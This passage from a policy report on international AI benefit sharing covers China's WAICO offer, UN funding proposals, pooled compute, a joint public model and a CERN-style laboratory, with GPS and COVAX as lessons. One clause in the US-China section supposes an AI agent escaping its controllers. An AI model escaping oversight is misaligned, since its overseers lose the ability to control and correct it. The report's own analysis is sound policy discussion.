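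The developer left Qwen entirely for product reasons, whereas loyalty to a country would have favored staying. This supports Munga's reading, but it is only one developer, who moved between two free models, so it does not show whether Ugandan developers would pay for a closed American model that Washington could cut off. The case also shows that open weights make it fairly easy to leave a supplier, since a team that owns its recordings and translations can use them to train whichever model comes next.

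The Chinese government gets diplomatic credit for these models, but companies trained them and decide which ones to publish. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. The WAICO agreement encourages open-source development without requiring companies to publish anything.

### Criticisms and replies

Changing a data centre is much harder than changing a model. A ministry that keeps its tax records on servers that a Chinese company built and maintains may need years and a lot of money to move them. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, connects WAICO to this dependence in an essay that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo published in translation. She sees WAICO as part of the same strategy as the Belt and Road Initiative, and expects it to invest in infrastructure too. Under the initiative, China has put about $1.5 trillion into construction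 contracts and investment abroad since 2013. Ramos writes that all of WAICO's founders are partners in the initiative, but this may be too strong, since Brazil declined to join it formally in 2024.

Chinese supporters of WAICO accept that dependence is a danger. Xiong reports that Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, warned in a lecture against exporting closed platforms that lock a country into one supplier. Shen wants local societies to be able to maintain and audit the systems they use. This is a good standard, and a government could apply it to Huawei as easily as to Microsoft. It could ask whether its own engineers can repair the system and whether it can move its data to another supplier at a price agreed in advance.

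Some members have enough AI capacity of their own to bargain with China. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan has its own supercomputer and national language models, and is planning data centres with a capacity of up to one gigawatt. Members like Lesotho and Laos most need the help but have less to bargain with.

Ramos also argues that China wants to lead in writing the world's AI rules, and that WAICO formalizes a split between blocs. She blames Washington too, for leaving international bodies and putting national competition first. China's influence over the rules would matter most for standards. If WAICO's members agreed on a data format that Chinese products already used, other suppliers would have to redesign their products.

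Beijing replies that developing countries have had too little say in existing bodies. Ramos provides some support for this, recalling that many countries had no part in drafting the OECD's AI principles, which governments must endorse to join its AI partnership. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said countries now compete for the chance to shape international rules, among other things. His government has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Members have real votes in the Council, but a host country can also exert influence through staff, funding and preparatory work. The best evidence of independence would be a Council decision against China's wishes.

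Censorship is a problem with the models themselves. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or repeat the government's position. Open weights offer a partial remedy because others can retrain the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. But retraining takes money and skill, and users may find a slanted summary harder to notice than a refusal. Censorship would not affect Grace, the bookkeeper in Malawi, when she checks her ledger, but it would be a greater concern for a ministry that wanted a history tutor for its schools.

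China has a clear commercial motive. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $177 billion, in 2025, and free models can bring customers to Chinese cloud services. The Huxiu commentator tells Chinese companies that they will win long-term business in other countries by helping them adapt data and train staff. Other WAICO members also hope to benefit commercially. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the organization would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

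A self-interested gift can still be useful, as Volvo's seat belt was. The motive matters more for predicting whether the giving will continue. Alibaba will probably keep publishing models while doing so wins it customers. It may stop once it has enough customers, or once its models are so far ahead that it can charge for all of them.

China also restricts what foreigners can get. It controls exports of rare earths, and in 2020 it added content-recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. These restrictions make it harder to take Xi's call to "oppose overstretching the national security concept" at face value. No government can cut off the users of a published model, as Washington did with a hosted one, so China's not having done so does not show how, in a crisis, it would treat foreigners who depended on a Chinese hosted service.

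### Public goods, aid and trade

Xi's offer combines several kinds of good under one name.

| Part of the offer | Rival? | Can someone exclude others? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | No | Hardly, once people have copies | Close to a global public good, which companies provide |
| Training places | Yes | Yes, the organisers choose who attends | Aid |
| Application centres | Yes, for staff time and equipment | Yes | Aid, with some promotion of trade |
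| MAZU software | No, though running it takes computers and staff | Yes, China chooses the countries | A club good, given as aid |
| A storm warning on the radio | No | No, for anyone in range | A local public good |
| Standards that WAICO publishes | No | No | A public good, if any supplier can meet them |
| Chinese cloud services and data centres | Yes, at busy times | Yes | Trade |

Only the published weights in China's offer already meet the economist's definition of a public good on a global scale. WAICO had little to do with them, since it did not exist when most of the companies released them. American models such as Gemma meet the definition just as well, so by that definition China's offer differs less from America's than the speeches suggest.

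The aid may still be worth more to the poorest countries than the public goods. Laos gains little from another free model if nobody there can adapt it, but 50 well-trained engineers could put several existing models to use. The training is both rival and excludable, so it isn't a public good in the economist's sense, but it could still be what Laos needs most if the courses are long enough to produce engineers.

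## The United Nations and proposals for shared funding, compute and models

China offered its training places as aid, on its own terms. Since 2024 the UN has been trying to organise similar aid in which every member state has a say. It has set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting, and Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a fund. Other proposals would have countries share chips, build a model together or run a joint laboratory.

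### What the UN has set up

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. In March, the United States led one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). In July, China led one on cooperation in building AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. They are recommendations, so they do not oblige any country to share anything.

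To advance some of these aims, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to fund AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. It also called for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who began a three-year term on 12 February 2026. It has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It assesses evidence and can tell governments which claims about AI are well supported, but it cannot make rules. The panel initially had consensus support, but when the Assembly appointed its members, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

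The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, and the second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended in Geneva. The Dialogue does not negotiate. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) report in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The Digital Cooperation Fund, an older and smaller fund for digital projects, planned to support both the Panel and the Dialogue in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

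Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, said in Geneva that "we must start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", IT-Online reports. The co-chairs' summary is more cautious. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. On AI for development, they wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". That point fits the evidence on adoption, but the summary is the co-chairs' account of a discussion and does not bind governments.

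The Dialogue's main strength is that everyone can attend. Camelli and de Mooij write that 118 countries have no part in the international AI initiatives outside the UN. But this openness also makes agreement harder. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs will probably have trouble getting beyond the lowest common denominator. For example, the United States, China and Malawi could easily agree that capacity matters, but would find it much harder to agree on whose chips Malawi should use.

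### What governments accepted in New Delhi and Shenzhen

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in its series to take place in the Global South, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. It did not require the governments that endorsed it to open their models or pay for servers.

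Leaders of the 21 economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum that includes the United States and China, adopted the Shenzhen Outlook in November 2026. The Outlook is voluntary and non-binding, and sets a four-year programme for digital trade, AI governance and other subjects. According to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), it calls for the use of digital tools in health care, public services and small firms, and for more vocational training and retraining of workers. These measures are meant to speed up adoption inside each economy.

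Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society take part in many international AI talks, but states still make the decisions and agree only to soft law, which no court can enforce. Soft law can still shape behaviour, as the OECD's AI principles did. It works better for shared definitions and tests, which cost little to adopt, than for transfers of money or chips.

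The United States and China also agreed to talk directly about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announced terms concern safety and incidents, and the reported details include no exchange of models or chips and no joint offer to other countries. Less than two months later, Washington tightened its limits on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The two governments can cooperate on incidents while competing in other areas, because a warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to both and gives away little capability.

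### The proposed global fund

Guterres made the case for a fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". In the lowest tier, electricity and internet connections are unreliable, structured data is scarce and hardly anyone has AI expertise. Private investors stay away because they expect little return. The fund would help a group of these countries move up one tier within two to four years by giving each a national strategy and a minimum of skills, compute, data and models.

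The report proposes starting with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would run the fund, and independent experts would assess each project. The fund would publish its decisions and close once it met its goals.

At the New Delhi summit, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). Accounts of the Geneva Dialogue mention calls for investment but no contributions to the fund. So far, member states have taken the smaller step of forming a network to exchange training and expertise, launched at a ceremony in Geneva the day before the Dialogue, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*.

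Companies have pledged money to other programmes. In September 2024 Google announced $120 million for AI education, according to The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education*. Eight companies, including Google, joined an American government partnership with more than $100 million in commitments, Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* reports. Together the two sums come to about 7% of Guterres's target, or less if they overlap. A company that runs its own programme can choose the countries, teach people to use its own products and take the credit, which it could not do through a pooled fund.

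The $3 billion target is small by the industry's standards. AI received $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), so the target is a little over 1% of that. If the fund spent the $3 billion on 50 countries over three years, each would get $20 million a year. At $2 per chip per hour, 500 chips would cost about $9 million of that, and the other $11 million could pay 275 engineers $40,000 each. On the assumptions of the earlier health ministry example, those chips could serve only about 310,000 people. The fund could therefore give a country a team that knows how to adapt models, but it could not pay for a national service.

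The report also suggests raising more through voluntary donations from technology companies of between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions. Unitaid, a health agency, has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a similar charge on airline tickets, but governments require airlines to collect that charge, whereas technology companies could choose not to take part.

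A second idea is to borrow against future aid. Donors would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the fund would sell bonds backed by those pledges and spend the proceeds at once. This method nearly doubled the money available to the vaccine alliance Gavi in its first five years. The report recommends it for data centres, where it fits less well because chips bought in 2027 would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them in 2047, whereas a vaccinated child stays protected for years. Bonds would suit buildings, power lines and schools better.

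The fund could also pay only when a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The choice of milestone matters because some can be met without any lasting use of AI. The UN report praises a German training programme because over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A country has only one national strategy, so several officials from one ministry may all have counted the same document, and a strategy can go unused. Paying for the share of clinics still using a system after two years would take longer to measure, but the target would be harder to meet through paperwork alone.

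### Four designs

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing. Countries or companies can share resources such as compute and data, widen access to AI systems, or hand over part of the money made from AI. The paper identifies three reasons to share: to support economic development, to help poorer countries decide their own technological future, and to advance the sharer's geopolitical aims.

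Different reasons for sharing AI favour different forms of sharing. A free account on an American model could help a cooperative in Malawi develop and would probably earn the United States some goodwill, but Malawi's access would depend on the US government's permission. A share of the proceeds would give recipients the most choice, but companies or governments would have to give up income, which raises again the objection that smaller rewards lead to less invention.

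Four designs put these forms into practice.

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for access and skills | Voluntary money and cloud credits | A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | Trained people, local data and some compute | $1–3 billion to start |
| Pooled compute | Chips, electricity and staff | Members, often by how much they pay | Hours on shared machines | About $18 million a year for every 1,000 chips |
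| Joint public model | Chip time, data and researchers | The institutions that build it | Weights, code and data that anyone can copy | Tens of millions of dollars for a modest model |
| International laboratory | Long-term state contributions and scientists | A council of member states | Research, and possibly frontier models | Billions of dollars a year |

The fund could start soonest because the UN already runs similar pooled funds, but it would protect a country from a cut-off less well than the other three. If it bought accounts on hosted models, the suppliers' governments could still suspend those accounts. It also depends on donors renewing their gifts, and the engineers it trains may leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The UN report suggests incentives for graduates to stay but doesn't say how much they would cost.

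### Pooled compute

Camelli and de Mooij report that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI. They propose regional centres with shared access, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Europe already shares a supercomputer for science, LUMI in Kajaani, Finland, which cost about €200 million. A European body paid half. A group of countries led by Finland paid the rest, and they share their half of the machine's time according to how much each contributed.

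Sharing computing capacity reduces the number of chips needed most when members are busy at different times. Suppose Bolivia, Malawi and Indonesia each need 1,000 chips at their busiest hour and 200 at other times. Separately they would need 3,000 chips, but if their busiest hours never coincided, they could share 1,400. Three neighbours in southern Africa would save far fewer chips, because their clinics open at the same hour. A regional centre is easier to govern and keeps patient records closer to where patients live, but it loses most of the reduction in chips.

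Dividing computing time by contribution would leave the poorest countries with very little, while dividing it by need would give richer members less reason to join. One compromise would reserve, say, a fifth of the hours for countries that pay nothing. Members would still have to agree on uses. They could use the same chips to adapt a model for farmers or for hacking, so the operator would have to vet users, and some governments would object to a foreign committee examining their projects.

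Another weakness is that the host country could seize the machines or restrict access in a crisis. Nearly all the best chips also fall under American export controls, so Washington could refuse to license a centre's next shipment. Two or three sites in countries with different alliances would reduce the risk but would require duplicate staff and buildings.

### A jointly built public model

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a language model and release nearly everything that went into it. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model on 2 September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and roughly 40% of the tokens were not in English. Along with the weights and training code, they published the means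 to reconstruct the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

Training the larger version of Apertus took roughly six million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour, before salaries and failed attempts. The wider Swiss research programme behind it had an initial allocation of more than ten million chip-hours and about 20 million Swiss francs. A similar model would therefore cost a percent or two of Guterres's $3 billion.

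The price is low because Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out. Qwen and Gemma were also free by then, so a Ugandan developer who only wanted the most capable free model had little reason to choose the Swiss one. A public model has to offer something that companies do not, such as training data that anyone can inspect, or good performance in a language with no market value. It also has to keep offering this, because a joint project that lost its funding after releasing one model would leave users with software that soon became outdated.

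Apertus is also the work of one country. An international version would be a best-shot good, so each government would prefer to download the result after others had paid for it. The builders would have to agree on questions that Swiss universities could settle among themselves, such as whose copyright law applies to the training data and what the model should answer when a pupil asks about Tiananmen Square or Kashmir. If every member had a veto, the safest choice would often be for the model to refuse to answer. It might be better to share a basic model and let each country or university adapt its own copy.

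No government could withdraw the published weights, but users would still need computers to run them. The smaller version of Apertus fits on a good desktop computer, but the larger one takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs several expensive chips. A joint model and pooled compute would therefore work better together than either alone.

### An international laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. By 2025 it had 25 members. Each member has one vote in CERN's Council and pays according to its national income. CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its researchers had invented.

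The comparison is popular with people who want governments to build AI together. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, which lists seven proposed functions, including joint research and the distribution of benefits. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison in February 2025 for a €20 billion plan to build very large AI data centres. That plan mainly offers computing power to European companies and researchers, so it is closer to pooled compute than to a laboratory with its own research programme.

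A joint laboratory would suit parts of AI where a single strong attempt can serve everyone. Scientists from many countries could work on formal verification, or on tests for hidden abilities in models, and publish their results. Each government would save the cost of repeating the work and would be more likely to trust tests that its own scientists had helped to design.

An international laboratory modelled on CERN would find it hard to build frontier models. Members pay CERN around 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or about $1.5 billion. If CERN spent all of this on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could rent about 85,000 for the year, fewer than the 100,000 planned for one of the European Commission's largest data centres. CERN also moves slowly. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the machine first ran in September 2008. AI companies' rivals catch up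 with them within months, so a laboratory that took even two years to agree on a site would begin far behind.

Particle physics also has little immediate commercial or military value, so a state loses nothing when a rival's physicists learn the mass of the Higgs boson. If a joint laboratory trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, following CERN's rule and publishing it would give everyone that ability. If the members kept it closed, they would be running a club of many governments, each with staff who could leak the weights. The United States would also have to contribute knowledge that it now spends heavily to protect. The most likely members are therefore countries that are behind, so the laboratory would be more useful as a second supplier than as a way of sharing frontier AI.

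### GPS, opened by one state

States that lead in an important technology have sometimes opened it to the world. The US military built the Global Positioning System, whose satellites let a receiver calculate where it is. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. It became fully operational in 1995.

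The Defense Department deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than its own, adding errors that could put receivers off by about 100 metres. The US Coast Guard, part of the same government, undid much of this by broadcasting corrections that helped ships find their true position. President Clinton had the errors switched off on the night of 1 May 2000, and accuracy improved to within about 20 metres. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add such errors.

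GPS is a good example of how a country can keep its lead in a technology and still share the benefits. The United States kept control of the system and a better signal for its military, while the whole world got a free service. In 2019 the research institute RTI estimated that GPS had produced about $1.4 trillion in benefits for American businesses and consumers alone, most of it after 2010. Much of this came from companies that put receivers in phones, tractors and delivery vans decades after GPS was invented, as diffusion theory would predict.

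Free access to GPS did not remove other governments' fear of losing it. The European Union spent more than €10 billion on its own system, Galileo, which began services in 2016, and China completed a global version of BeiDou in 2020. Both projects continued after Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal. Free and reliable service did not persuade American allies to rely entirely on GPS, so a promise of "trusted partner" status is unlikely to persuade them to rely entirely on American AI after the order of June 2026. The 2007 decision was more convincing than a promise because it removed Washington's means of degrading the signal. An equivalent for AI might be a copy of a model's weights in an allied country, which the ally could run if Washington suspended the service, though the copy would give thieves another target.

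Hosted AI models differ from GPS in cost and control. Serving a billion more users would take a huge number of chips, while a billion more GPS receivers would not weaken the signal. GPS satellites also broadcast without identifying who receives the signal. The US government could degrade it for everyone or jam it in one area, but could not deny it to French users while serving Americans beside them. An AI company can see each account and request, so it can exclude particular users far more easily. Published weights resemble GPS more closely in this respect, although users have to pay for their own computing.

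### COVAX, a pool that richer buyers overtook

COVAX is a cautionary example for anyone designing a fund. Gavi, the World Health Organization and a vaccine research coalition set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly for all participating countries. Each country was to receive enough for 20% of its people before any received more. Buying jointly was meant to spread the risk that a particular vaccine failed and give small countries the bargaining power of a large buyer.

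Rich countries joined or donated to COVAX while also signing their own contracts with vaccine manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, high-income countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved just over half of all doses ordered in advance, while COVAX was still raising money. By the end of that year it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, not far from what Guterres now wants for AI, but other buyers were already ahead of it in line for doses. COVAX had also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government held back exports when infections surged there in early 2021.

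COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth only in January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Governments have still not reached a consensus on doing better next time. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States voting against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026).

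An AI fund that tried to buy the newest chips or early access to the newest models would face the same queue. It would do better to have cash before a shortage begins, reserve computing power years ahead, and use suppliers in several countries so that one government's export ban could not cut off its entire supply. Pooled compute could also fail if members withdrew their chips whenever they needed them at home. Because a government under pressure from its own voters will not be generous, the agreement would have to specify in advance what happens in a shortage.

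For most other uses of AI, delay matters much less than it did with vaccines. A person who waited a year for a vaccine could die, whereas a cooperative that waits a year for a given level of AI performance may pay a thirteenth of the price. Rich countries also cannot use up the supply of an open model by downloading it first.

COVAX's second problem is closer to the one most poor countries face with AI. In early 2022 it had 436 million doses to allocate, but low-income countries asked for only 100 million by the end of May. Many lacked the refrigerators, transport and health workers to use more. An AI fund would start in roughly the same position, with plenty of cheap models and too few people to deploy them.
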